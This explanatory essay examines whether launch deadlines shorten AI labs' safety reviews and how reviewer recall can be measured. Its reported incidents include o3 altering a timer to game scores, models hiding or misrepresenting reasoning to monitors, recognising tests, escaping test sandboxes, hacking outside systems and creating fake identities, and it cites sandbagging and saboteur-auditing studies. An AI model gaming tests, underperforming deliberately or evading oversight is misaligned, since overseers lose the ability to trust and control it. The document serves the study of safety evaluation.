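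Hardly anyone disputes that there was pressure. In a statement quoted in MedPage Today's *EPA Scientists Say They Were Pressured to Downplay Health Harms From Chemicals*, the EPA itself said that political leaders in the previous administration had put "intense pressure" on managers and scientists to review and approve chemicals more quickly. It is much less clear whether the pressure let dangerous chemicals through. In the peanut-oil case, the assessor noticed the possible hazard, so testing the assessor's recall would have found nothing wrong. To detect findings lost after that point, an organisation has to compare what its reviewers first wrote with what it finally published.

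## Reports of shortened safety testing at AI labs

Congress set the EPA's 90-day deadline, but AI labs' leaders usually choose their own launch dates. Employees, journalists and outside evaluators have described several safety reviews that had to fit a launch date.

### Launch dates instead of quotas

The pressure these people describe comes from launch dates, which work differently from quotas for individual reviewers, such as a number of tests for each engineer to finish in a week. None of them describes a quota like that, though a lab could have one without outsiders knowing.

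Unlike a higher quota, a launch date doesn't have to shorten a review, because the lab can start testing earlier, bring in more people or postpone the launch.

Testing comes near the end of a project, so delays at any earlier stage can shorten it. Suppose a lab plans to have a model ready four weeks before launch, with three weeks for testing and one for writing up the results and making a decision. If training finishes two weeks late and the launch date stays the same, the testers have one week instead of three.

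A tester who finds a serious problem two days before a launch may hold up the whole company, whereas an examiner who searches for too long only falls behind on a personal target. Like the EPA's assessors, the tester could therefore have a reason to keep quiet, even after a thorough search.

### One week for GPT-4o

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had fit its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into one week to meet a May launch date. The article relied on three unnamed people familiar with the matter, who said that some of the safety team felt pressured to hurry and that OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before testing began.

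The length of the tests is well established, because another unnamed source, a member of the team responsible for them, confirmed it. He said a week was enough to complete the tests, but admitted that the timing had been "squeezed" and that the team was rethinking its approach. The Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week* (2024) quotes a spokeswoman as saying the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process".

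The dispute is about whether a week was enough. The team had spent some weeks on dry runs and had booked human evaluators in several cities, so it presumably spent little of that week setting up. Other safety work also took place outside that week. OpenAI reports that more than 70 outside experts helped assess GPT-4o's risks, and that it used weaknesses in earlier versions to design tests. But a team can complete every planned test and still lack time to investigate an unexpected result.

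OpenAI's leaders had also agreed that if the tests turned up anything alarming, the company would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. This was a sensible precaution, since a tester could report a problem without cancelling the launch. But it didn't give anyone more time, and the team warned the Safety Advisory Group that it too would have to analyse the results quickly.

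The article doesn't describe any danger that the tests missed, and the staff had expected the model to pass. That expectation is only partly reassuring, because people in laboratory search tasks miss more targets when they expect to find few.

One named source suggests that GPT-4o was not an isolated case. William Saunders, an engineer who left OpenAI that February, before the GPT-4o tests, described a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work to meet shipping dates. He was giving a general impression and did not describe a particular test.

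### From six months to days

In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups just days to test its latest models, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that testers had only days for the new o3 model, compared with six months for GPT-4, released in 2023.

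One person said that testers found some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities only two months into the process, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*. In the search model, testers who need two months on average to find such a capability have a 95% chance of finding it within six months and an 11% chance within a week.

OpenAI replied that it had automated some of the tests and now needed less time. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. The reply has some merit, since GPT-4's testers presumably had to invent many of their methods as they went. If automation made the search ten times as fast, a week of testing would have a 69% chance of finding the capability in the example.

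But automation probably doesn't speed up every kind of search equally. It can put thousands of known questions to a model overnight, and is much less help in finding dangers that nobody has written a test for. If GPT-4's late discoveries were dangers of this kind, the time saved on routine tests would make up for a short review only if the testers used it for open-ended searching.

The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI had skimped on one slow safety test. Testers can fine-tune a model, or train it further on specialised data such as material on viruses, to find out how dangerous it could become if misused. This requires custom datasets and outside experts. OpenAI had reportedly done it only with older, less capable models, and its safety report on o3-mini gave a fine-tuning result only for GPT-4o. The company replied that there was no agreed standard for fine-tuning and that it disclosed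 its methods.

OpenAI released o3 five days after the article. Its safety report describes tests of specially trained versions of the model, including one that answers any request, however harmful. Testing that version measures what the model already knows, but not what it could learn from new data. This could matter because OpenAI judged that o3 was nearly able to help novices create known biological threats. When a model is that close to a threshold, even a modest underestimate of its abilities can lead reviewers to wrongly place it below the threshold.

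Another complaint was that testers often examined checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved before training is complete. A former technical employee called this bad practice. OpenAI said the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. It also ran a last round of automated tests on the versions of o3 it was preparing to launch. Those tests should catch any large change in what they measure.

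Eight sources are stronger evidence than three, but these were also anonymous. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes a critic by name, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, who said that AI companies are "all in a rush". He mainly objected that no law requires them to tell the public what their models can do.

Comparing six months with a few days is also crude, because it measures calendar time rather than hours worked. Twenty people testing for a week work as many hours as one person testing for almost five months. Nobody has published the hours spent testing either model.

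### What METR found in 15 days

METR, a nonprofit that tests models for catastrophic risks, was one of the outside groups that examined o3. OpenAI says METR tested earlier checkpoints of the model over 15 days. That is longer than the "days" the Financial Times reported, but testers may well have had different amounts of time.

METR wrote that it had evaluated o3 "in a relatively short time" and with only simple scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task step by step. In the same passage, quoted in Briefly's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR added that it would expect better performance from the model with more effort. In other words, METR thought it had underestimated what o3 could do.

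Some press coverage took METR's statement to mean that it had less time to test o3 than OpenAI's earlier model o1. All Global News' *OpenAI Partner Limited Testing Time for O3 AI Model* notes that TechCrunch later corrected this, so the statement is not evidence that METR's access was shrinking.

Even in 15 days, METR found that o3 cheated to get a better score in about 1% of all attempts. On one task, which asked it to make a program run faster, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs, for example by altering the timer.

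Testers can easily find behaviour that a model shows 1% of the time, even in a short review. In 300 attempts, a tester has a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the behaviour occurs once in 10,000 attempts, the chance is 3%. Shortening a review mostly reduces the chance of finding rare behaviour, which matters in a product with millions of users.

More time would not have solved every problem. METR saw no sign that o3 was deliberately underperforming on tests, but couldn't rule it out from the model's outputs alone. According to OpenAI's summary, reliable detection would probably require analysis of the model's internal reasoning. When METR tested GPT-5 a few months later, METR had access to that reasoning and to OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions about the model. Both made METR more confident in its results, according to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). Evaluators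 with good access may therefore catch more in two weeks than evaluators with poor access would in two months.

### Testing windows up to late 2026

Outside evaluators have published how long they had to test several newer models. SecureBio, which tests for biological dangers, gives exact dates in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026).

| Model | Outside evaluator | Time with the model before release |
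| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | access to an earlier checkpoint a week before release |
| o3 (April 2025) | METR | 15 days |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | METR (2026) | 10 business days |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) | METR (2026) | 10 business days |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | SecureBio | 18 days from first access to final report |

Ten business days is about two weeks, so METR had roughly as long with the two Claude models as with o3. On these figures, outside access did not keep shrinking after the spring of 2025. But the figures cover only OpenAI and Anthropic, and Google, Meta and xAI may not give outsiders the same access. They also leave out the labs' own testing, which may start much earlier.

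A two-week review may also cover less than it used to. For Mythos 5.1, METR relied mainly on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks and an interview with a staff member, and used its own tests as a supplement. METR's summaries for Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 came out only three weeks apart. If it spent the full two weeks on each, it had at most about a week between them. METR isn't obliged to test every model, but for a small group of evaluators, successive launches could start to work like a quota.

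Time isn't always the main constraint, however. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still couldn't find the upper limit of the model's abilities. It said it would need more hard tasks. Postponing the launch by a month would have helped only if METR could have written those tasks in that time.

METR also had unusually deep access to GPT-5.6 Sol that month, including the final version and one without safeguards. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. The result depended so heavily on how METR counted the cheating that longer access would not have settled the result (METR, 2026).

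These published summaries are more reliable than anonymous accounts on dates and methods, but less reliable on whether evaluators felt rushed, because Anthropic could edit METR's summaries and OpenAI had to approve one.

### A failure that a short review caught

SecureBio's review of GPT-6.2 Astra is the best-documented example of a short review that worked. SecureBio got access to the model on October 26, sent OpenAI preliminary findings on October 30 and delivered its final report on November 13. OpenAI released the model on November 17.

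In one of its tests, SecureBio asks a model to help get around the checks that DNA manufacturers use to spot dangerous orders. OpenAI trains its models to refuse such requests and also uses separate software to block them. With the software switched off, earlier models had refused every request in the test, but the first version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1%. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused them all. The versions with full safeguards blocked every request throughout, so the failure was in a backup layer. It would still have mattered if someone had tricked the software or had permission to use the model without it.

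This problem was easy to find, in the search model's terms. When refusals fall from 100% to 2%, ten requests are almost certain to reveal the drop. The case shows that four days can be enough to find a large failure and that OpenAI was willing to fix one shortly before a launch. It is much weaker evidence about subtle failures. SecureBio received updated launch candidates on November 6, which gave it a week to test them before its final report. OpenAI then had four days to act on anything new.

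OpenAI also found in its own tests that the new models were worse than earlier ones at resisting jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around safeguards. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the company changed the models' refusals in response, but considers the problem only partly fixed.

### Safety reports that come out late

Labs usually summarise their tests in a system card or model card. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on the day it released the models, but labs have sometimes published the card after the release. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card in April. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published a model card in August.

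A late report doesn't prove that the tests were late or hurried. SecureBio published its account of GPT-6.2 Astra 15 days after the release, but OpenAI had received the findings before the release. A lab can also publish its report on launch day after a very rushed review. But when a report is late, outsiders lose the chance to notice a missing test before people start using the model.

### When a finding moves the date

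Labs don't always put the launch date first. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it couldn't rule out critical cybersecurity risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). In September, the company said that the release was near and that it would at first limit the most powerful hacking abilities to trusted testers.

It did this under considerable commercial pressure. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing for potentially record-breaking stock market listings.

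Still, the delay followed an alarming finding. It shows that OpenAI will move a date when reviewers have found something, but not that it will give more time to a reviewer who has found nothing yet and needs another two weeks to look for a deep problem.

Adding safety protections can also take time away from testing. That summer, models that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke out of their test environments and got into real computer systems. Both companies paused some evaluations while they added monitoring and other protections, according to Fortune (2026). If the launch date doesn't move after such a pause, the remaining tests have to fit into fewer days.

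### Staff doubts in November 2026

Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that by November 2026, many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest unreleased models could be released safely. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

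That is a much larger group than in the earlier reports, and it spans two companies. But the sources are unnamed, and readers can't tell from the article what share of the staff agrees with them.

Their main complaint, unlike the one about GPT-4o, is that researchers lack reliable ways to control the most advanced models, some of which hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Mowshowitz notes a related problem in GPT-6.2 Astra, which showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested. If a model behaves well only during tests, repeating the same tests for another month won't reveal much. Developing better tests might, but that could take far longer than any lab normally waits between finishing a model and launching it.

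Some employees feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and Anthropic's head of alignment had written publicly in September that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe. This second concern is about the pace of the whole field, which a longer review of one model would barely affect.

In response to these concerns, OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so had downsides, and that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. It also argued that keeping a model internal doesn't make the model safe.

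OpenAI's agents hacked into the AI company Hugging Face while OpenAI was still testing them, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). A later launch date would not have prevented this. OpenAI says it has since added an alignment evaluation that a model must pass before staff can use it internally. This protects against more than a pre-launch check does, but it also gives reviewers a second, earlier deadline.

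### Problems found after release

The most direct evidence against short reviews would be a serious problem that users found and a longer review would have caught. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is a plausible example. It made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily, and OpenAI withdrew it within days.

The case is mixed evidence that testers needed more time. OpenAI later wrote that some of its expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. But its launch checks included no specific test for flattery, its other results looked good, and people who tried the update seemed to like it, so the company released it. With another week or two, the testers might have turned their unease into a measurement, which would have been harder to overrule. But the company could also have avoided the mistake without extra time by taking their unease more seriously.

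A result that outsiders publish after a launch can look like something the lab's reviewers missed, even when they had caught it. Two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra's release, EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reported that the model had completed every test in the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulation of an attack on a company network. OpenAI had already put the model in its highest category for hacking ability, so the result confirmed that rating.

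The same institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during hacking tests, such as attempts to create fake online identities and insert malicious code into a public software project. Most involved Claude Mythos 5. These actions would count as misses only if the labs had released the models without knowing they might do this. Even then, the labs might have missed them because their tests were less realistic rather than shorter.

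Nobody has published a count of the problems that labs' reviewers missed, or compared similar models whose reviews differed in length. Comparing GPT-4 with o3 wouldn't isolate the effect of review time, because o3 was more capable and OpenAI tested it with newer methods. Counting the problems that users report wouldn't be enough either. People will find more of the faults in a model with hundreds of millions of users than in one with few, even if reviewers spent the same time on both.

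## Measuring thoroughness directly

An AI lab knows how many days its reviewers spent on a model, but not what share of the model's problems they found. A manager can estimate that share by planting known problems, having someone else review the same items, comparing what two reviewers found separately, or waiting for missed problems to cause trouble.

### False bombs in real luggage

Many airports test their screeners every day with fake threats. Software adds a pre-recorded X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's real bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects something presses a button and learns at once whether the threat was fake. The airport tracks what share of the fakes each screener finds. In the European Union, screeners who score too low need extra training.

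In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues tested whether these scores predict how well screeners catch real prohibited items. They used results for 1.2 million fake threats and 728 screeners at one European airport, along with 1,184 covert tests in which people tried to get real prohibited items past the screeners. The screeners caught 79% of these items. A screener whose score was one standard deviation higher had about 46% higher odds of passing a covert test, enough to raise a 79% chance to about 85%.

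Screeners found a larger share of the seeded fakes than of the real items, so a score of 90% doesn't mean that they catch 90% of real threats. The scores are better for comparing different screeners, or the same screeners before and after a change. A manager can use these comparisons to judge a speed target if there are enough seeded fakes. For a recall of *r* on *n* seeded fakes, the standard error is √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n*).

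| Seeded items | Standard error at 80% recall | Plausible range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 9 points | 62–98% |
| 100 | 4 points | 72–88% |
| 400 | 2 points | 76–84% |

With 20 seeds, a manager can barely tell a careful reviewer from a careless one. An employer needs about 290 seeds at each speed to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in recall from 80% to 70%. Fifteen reviewers with 20 seeds each would provide that many, so a quota's effect is much easier to measure for a team than for one person.

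Buser and colleagues found that about 100 seeds per screener were enough for a rough ranking, in which 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. Reaching 90% required 357 seeds per screener in the first half-year of the data and 728 in the last, more than any of them saw. Scores had risen towards the maximum by then, so they varied less between screeners. The screeners may have become better at the job or learned to recognise the pictures.

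Some fakes are also easy to recognise as fakes. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger had 51 screeners rate 600 of these images for *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022). About a third looked wrong, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, or a gun on top of a small purse, where a terrorist would be unlikely to put it. The problem affected 65% of the images with loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those with a bag.

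If reviewers learn to spot seeds, their scores can hide a fall in recall. Suppose they recognise a third of the seeds as fakes and always flag those, but catch the rest as often as they catch real problems. If they catch 60% of real problems, they score 73% on the seeds. If a new quota cuts their catch rate for real problems to 40%, they still score 60%. In the worst case, they look for editing mistakes instead of weapons.

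Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest fakes when the average score approaches 90%. An airport can also prepare images of whole bags in advance, which lets it discard unrealistic ones and include harmless bags to measure false alarms.

A hospital could mix old scans into a radiologist's work in the same way, and a platform could mix old posts into a moderator's queue. Published evidence on seeding in those jobs is scarce. People also find a larger share of targets when targets are more common, so recall may be higher in a seeded queue than in an unseeded one.

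### Models with planted flaws

AI researchers have begun to seed whole models with hidden flaws. One team trains a flaw into a model, and auditors who don't know what it is try to find it.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues describe such a test of Anthropic's own audits in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026). They trained three models to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. An AI agent produced about 2,100 test conversations. Bowman, who plays a similar role in the company's real audits, had two hours to judge the models and got all five right.

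The agent's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The evidence against the other two was in individual conversations, but averaging over thousands of them hid it. Bowman found it by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. Reviewers whose manager let them read only the summary to save time would have missed two saboteurs.

An auditor with a true recall of 37% would catch three out of three about one time in 20, so this result doesn't establish perfect recall. The saboteurs also hadn't learned to hide what they were doing.

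In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave a team of three or four people a much harder problem, which was to identify which of five models were deliberately underperforming on tests of their abilities. In 160 person-hours, the team classified one model correctly, missed one of the underperforming models and wrongly flagged all three honest ones. With another 80 person-hours and permission to retrain the models, they classified two of the five correctly. The team gained new methods as well as time, so the improvement can't be attributed to time alone.

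Other exercises use AI agents as the auditors. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), a single agent uncovered a model's hidden goal in 13% of attempts, and pooling many agents' findings raised this to 42%. For *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty. Their agent could write 25,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per investigation and then make ten guesses.

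| Exercise | Auditor | Effort allowed | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Treutlein and colleagues | One person, with an agent's test conversations | 2 hours | All 5 models right |
| Taylor and colleagues | 3–4 people | 160 person-hours | 1 of 5 right |
| Taylor and colleagues, second phase | Same team, with retraining | 80 more person-hours | 2 of 5 right |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | AI agent with ordinary chat | 25,000 tokens | Flaw found in 35.5% of runs |
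| Sheshadri and colleagues | AI agent with the best added tool | 25,000 tokens | Flaw found in 58% of runs |

The results seem to depend more on how well the flaw was hidden than on how long the auditors had. In AuditBench, the best tool led the agent to the flaw in 87% of runs on the easiest group of models, but was little help on the hardest. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports on 163 models with planted biases, and an agent's success depended heavily on whether the bias concerned race, gender or age. A lab can therefore greatly change its measured recall by choosing which flaws to plant. Anthropic also warns that planted behaviours may not resemble the flaws that real models develop.

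None of these exercises tested the effect of launch pressure by giving comparable auditors different deadlines to find the same flaws. That experiment should be fairly cheap to run with AI agents. Sheshadri and colleagues could rerun their investigations with different token budgets, such as 5,000 and 100,000, and plot recall against budget. People are harder to test because someone who has already found a flaw can't search for it afresh, and the results for agents might not apply to them.

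### Reviewing again without knowing the first result

Blind re-review uses real problems instead of planted ones. Someone other than the reviewer or the reviewer's manager draws a random sample of finished items, including items that passed. Reviewers who choose the sample themselves may pick their best work, as one patent examiner admitted to doing. A second reviewer, ideally with no quota, then examines the sampled items without seeing the first decision.

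Suppose a reviewer flags 50 of 1,000 items and passes 950. The second reviewer checks all 50 flagged items and finds that 45 have real problems. The second reviewer also checks 190 passed items, a fifth of the 950, and finds 4 misses, which suggests about 20 in all. Estimated recall is 45 / (45 + 20), or 69%. Because the estimate is based on only 4 misses, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 47% to 89%.

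Checking only the flagged items would have shown that the reviewer is right 90% of the time, but not how many problems the reviewer missed. In *ReproBridge* (2026), two AI auditors looked for invalid results among apparently successful attempts to reproduce machine-learning research, and two people checked 818 of the outcomes, whether or not the auditors had flagged them. Judged only by their flags, which were correct 89% and 86% of the time, the auditors looked about equally good. But the first caught 80% of the invalid results and the second caught 62%.

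Hiding the first reviewer's reasoning can also change the verdict. *PaperAnchor* (2026) describes checks on numbers in AI-written drafts. In an early audit, the checkers could read an explanation of where each number came from. A blind re-audit of the contested numbers reached a different verdict on 17 of the 40 errors that the early audit had reported. For the main audit, the researchers drew 300 numbers at random before looking up any verdict.

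Small samples are a common weakness. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an AI auditor from a different company's model family drew its own random sample of 30 papers at each stage of a research review. It found no wrong figures in the data that other agents had extracted. This result is encouraging, but a clean sample of 30 is compatible with errors in almost 10% of papers. At an earlier stage, the auditor agreed with 83% of decisions and disagreed with the rest because it couldn't open some of the papers, so someone has to look into disagreements before counting them as misses.

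Like any recheck, blind re-review can't reveal a problem that both reviewers miss.

### Estimating what two reviewers both missed

Two reviewers who work separately can estimate how many problems neither of them found. Suppose Ana finds 12 problems in an AI model, Ben finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. Ben found 6 of Ana's 12, so his recall is about 50%. If his 10 problems are half of the total, there are 20. Together they found 16 different problems, which leaves 4 that neither found.

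estimated total = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20

Together they found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different problems, so about 4 remain. Biologists use the same method to estimate animal populations, by marking the animals they catch and seeing how many of the marked ones turn up in a second catch.

The estimate is very rough with numbers this small. If Ana and Ben had shared 5 problems instead of 6, the estimate would be 7 unfound, and if they had shared 7, it would be 2. El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, recommend a version by Chapman that corrects a bias in small samples:

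(12 + 1) × (10 + 1) / (6 + 1) − 1 = 19.4

They simulated inspections of software with 30 defects and used the estimate to decide whether to reinspect it. Chapman's version gave better decisions than the usual practice of never reinspecting. But *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections*, which used data from real inspections, found that no version was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors and the estimates were substantially too low.

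The main reason is that reviewers share blind spots. The formula assumes that Ben is as likely to find a problem Ana missed as one she found. In practice, both tend to find the easy problems and miss the deep ones. Suppose a model has 20 easy problems and 10 deep ones, and each reviewer has an 80% chance of finding each easy problem and a 10% chance of finding each deep one.

| Expected number | Easy | Deep | All |
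| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Present | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Found by each reviewer | 16 | 1 | 17 |
| Found by both | 12.8 | 0.1 | 12.9 |
| Missed by both | 0.8 | 8.1 | 8.9 |

About nine problems remain, nearly all of them deep, but the formula gives 17 × 17 / 12.9, or about 22 problems in total, which implies that only one remains. A low estimate is therefore a poor reason to stop looking, though a high one is still a good reason to continue.

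Running the same AI reviewer twice makes this worse. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), a test by a software security company, Claude Opus 4.6 found all the reference flaws of some kinds, such as those that let an attacker run database commands, but none of several other kinds, including unencrypted connections. The reference list came from Snyk's own scanner, so it isn't a complete list of real flaws. Two runs would agree closely on the kinds the model can find, and the formula would give too low an estimate of the flaws remaining.

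Reviewers with different methods are less likely to share blind spots. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) describes a reference answer that silently left out two samples. Human experts missed this, but all five AI models caught it. In AuditBench, an agent using ordinary chat detected a planted concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs and excessive deference to users in only 17. With summaries from an automated testing tool, it detected the concern for animal welfare in 37 runs and the deference in 41. But if two reviewers specialise in different problems, their lists overlap too little and the estimate comes out too high. False alarms also inflate the estimate, so somebody has to confirm the findings before calculating it.

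### Incidents and recalls

Incidents and recalls can expose problems that nobody thought to plant and every reviewer missed, but this may take a long time. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside computer systems during a hacking test. The model was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left it connected. Anthropic did not discover this until August.

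Anthropic had already searched about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three similar incidents on July 30. That search missed a set of transcripts containing the January case. The company then searched 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents, but no others as serious. Finding the known incidents again is some evidence of good recall, although the company presumably designed the wider search with them in mind.

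Its pre-release audits hadn't revealed misbehaviour this severe. They had never included a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs about whether it was real and had no permitted solution.

The delay can also make a faster pace look safer than it is. Suppose missed problems surface at a steady rate and take a year on average, so that only 39% have surfaced after six months. If a new quota doubles the misses, a manager who looks after six months will see about 79 for every 100 misses under the old quota, and may think that reviewers have improved. A fair comparison would count the misses that had surfaced six months after each review under both quotas, though it would still leave out harm that is never traced to its cause.

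However, past incidents make realistic seeds. Anthropic ran its newer monitoring systems on transcripts of the incidents. Monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event caught all of them except the one involving Claude Mythos 5, which they would have missed because the model's reasoning led them to classify the incident as a simulation.

### Applying the methods before a release

A lab releases too few models to plant known flaws in hundreds of them, but its reviewers, human or AI, may judge thousands of test conversations for each model. The lab could mix in a hundred conversations with known bad behaviour and estimate recall to within a few percentage points. Second reviewers could also recheck a random sample of the conversations that the first reviewers passed, without seeing the first verdicts.

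Both methods measure whether reviewers recognise bad behaviour when they see it. To measure whether the reviewers' tests would elicit that behaviour, the lab has to give them whole models with planted flaws, under the same deadline as a real review. It should also include some clean models to measure false alarms, because a team could achieve perfect recall by flagging every model.

The two-reviewer estimate would require the lab's testers and an outside team to keep separate lists until both had finished. Outside reviewers often start from the lab's own results instead. METR, for example, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and noted some minor misbehaviour that the company's assessment hadn't caught. METR inferred that there might be more, using the same reasoning as the two-reviewer estimate but without calculating how much. It was also concerned that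 the model might recognise when it was being tested, which could easily lead separate teams to miss the same problems.

Even if reviewers catch most planted flaws, a clean result isn't strong evidence about very rare harms. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, examined eight sets of safety tests and found them adequate for frequent harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

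People deciding on a launch can use an estimate of recall to judge how much a clean review should reassure them about problems that the tests can reach. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a serious flaw, and reviewers never raise a false alarm. If their recall is 90%, a clean review lowers the chance to about 1%. If a shorter deadline cuts recall to 60%, a clean review lowers the chance only to about 4%.

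## Who sets the clock and who can stop a launch at an AI lab

A reviewer at an AI lab may miss a problem for lack of time. A reviewer with enough time may find the problem but keep quiet because the people running the launch influence their pay. If the reviewer does speak up, executives can launch the model anyway. These failures need different remedies, since a lab that gives its reviewers an extra month can still ignore what they find.

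| Design | What it mainly gives reviewers |
| --- | --- |
| Holding a model while its review is unfinished | Time, and some power to stop a launch |
| A minimum review period | Time |
| Pay and reporting lines separate from the launch team | Independence |
| Written authority to stop a release | A veto |
| Deeper review for riskier launches | Time where it matters most |
| Spare capacity | Time |
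| Outside review | Independence |
| AI tools | Time, if the employer lets reviewers keep it |

### Who approves a launch now

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is closer to the tests than the board's Safety and Security Committee, but the company's leaders can reject the group's advice. The committee oversees the leaders' decisions. In October 2025, as OpenAI restructured, Delaware's attorney general announced terms that let the committee halt a release even if the model is within the company's own risk thresholds.

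At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each risk report and decide what to do about the models it covers. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the directors. The board and the trust have to approve the report only if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk already posed by competitors' models. Anthropic's policy has no rule for resolving disagreements between the chief executive and the officer.

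The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets thresholds for dangerous abilities. Once a model reaches one, Google can make it generally available only after an internal governance body accepts the written case that it is safe.

The law mostly lets AI companies decide who sets review deadlines and who can stop a launch. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments by the time they release a new model. It allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation but doesn't require an official to approve a launch.

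The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. Signatories promise to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. The code helps companies comply with the AI Act, which lets the European Commission require a company to restrict or recall a model. OpenAI wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet the Californian and European requirements.

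### Holding a model until the review is finished

If a lab holds a model until its safety review is finished, running out of time doesn't lead to a launch, whereas at the patent office it leads to a granted patent. But reviewers can still meet a deadline by checking less. The FDA also holds drugs by default, and those it approved just before its deadlines had more safety problems later than those it approved at other times.

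One remedy would be for reviewers to list the checks they had planned but didn't complete. An executive who wanted to launch anyway would have to sign for each one. This wouldn't give reviewers more time, but it would record who decided to launch without those checks.

Pausing a training run or launch can be expensive. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards, after an unreleased model accessed outside systems during a test. As with the delay to Astra, the company held back once it knew about a problem.

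Labs have also left themselves exceptions. In its first policy, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the necessary protections in place, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI. Since February 2026, it has promised to delay only in certain situations, such as when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations. OpenAI's framework lets the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

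Anthropic's reason for the change is that if careful companies stop while others carry on, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace. This is a serious argument against pausing for a year or more, but a much weaker one against giving testers two more weeks to finish, because a competitor gains little in two weeks.

### A minimum period for the final model

A lab could guarantee its reviewers a fixed number of days, starting when they receive the version it intends to release. If training finished late, the lab would delay the launch rather than shorten the review.

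The closest thing to direct evidence from inside a lab comes from Anthropic. Its first policy required a round of tests every three months. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that its latest round had finished three days late. It said the extra days had improved its tests and its elicitation, which means drawing out the most a model can do. It lengthened the interval to six months to avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation". According to the policy's changelog, the three-month schedule had made teams put frequent testing ahead of more comprehensive testing and better methods.

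The two-task model predicts this when an employer sets a target for the measurable task. But Anthropic was explaining why it had missed a deadline and relaxed a rule, and it published no measure of what the rushed tests failed to catch.

None of the labs' rules or the laws described here sets a binding minimum for review time. The European code comes closest, asking companies to give evaluators adequate time and offering 20 business days as an example. METR had half that for each of the two Claude models it reviewed in September 2026.

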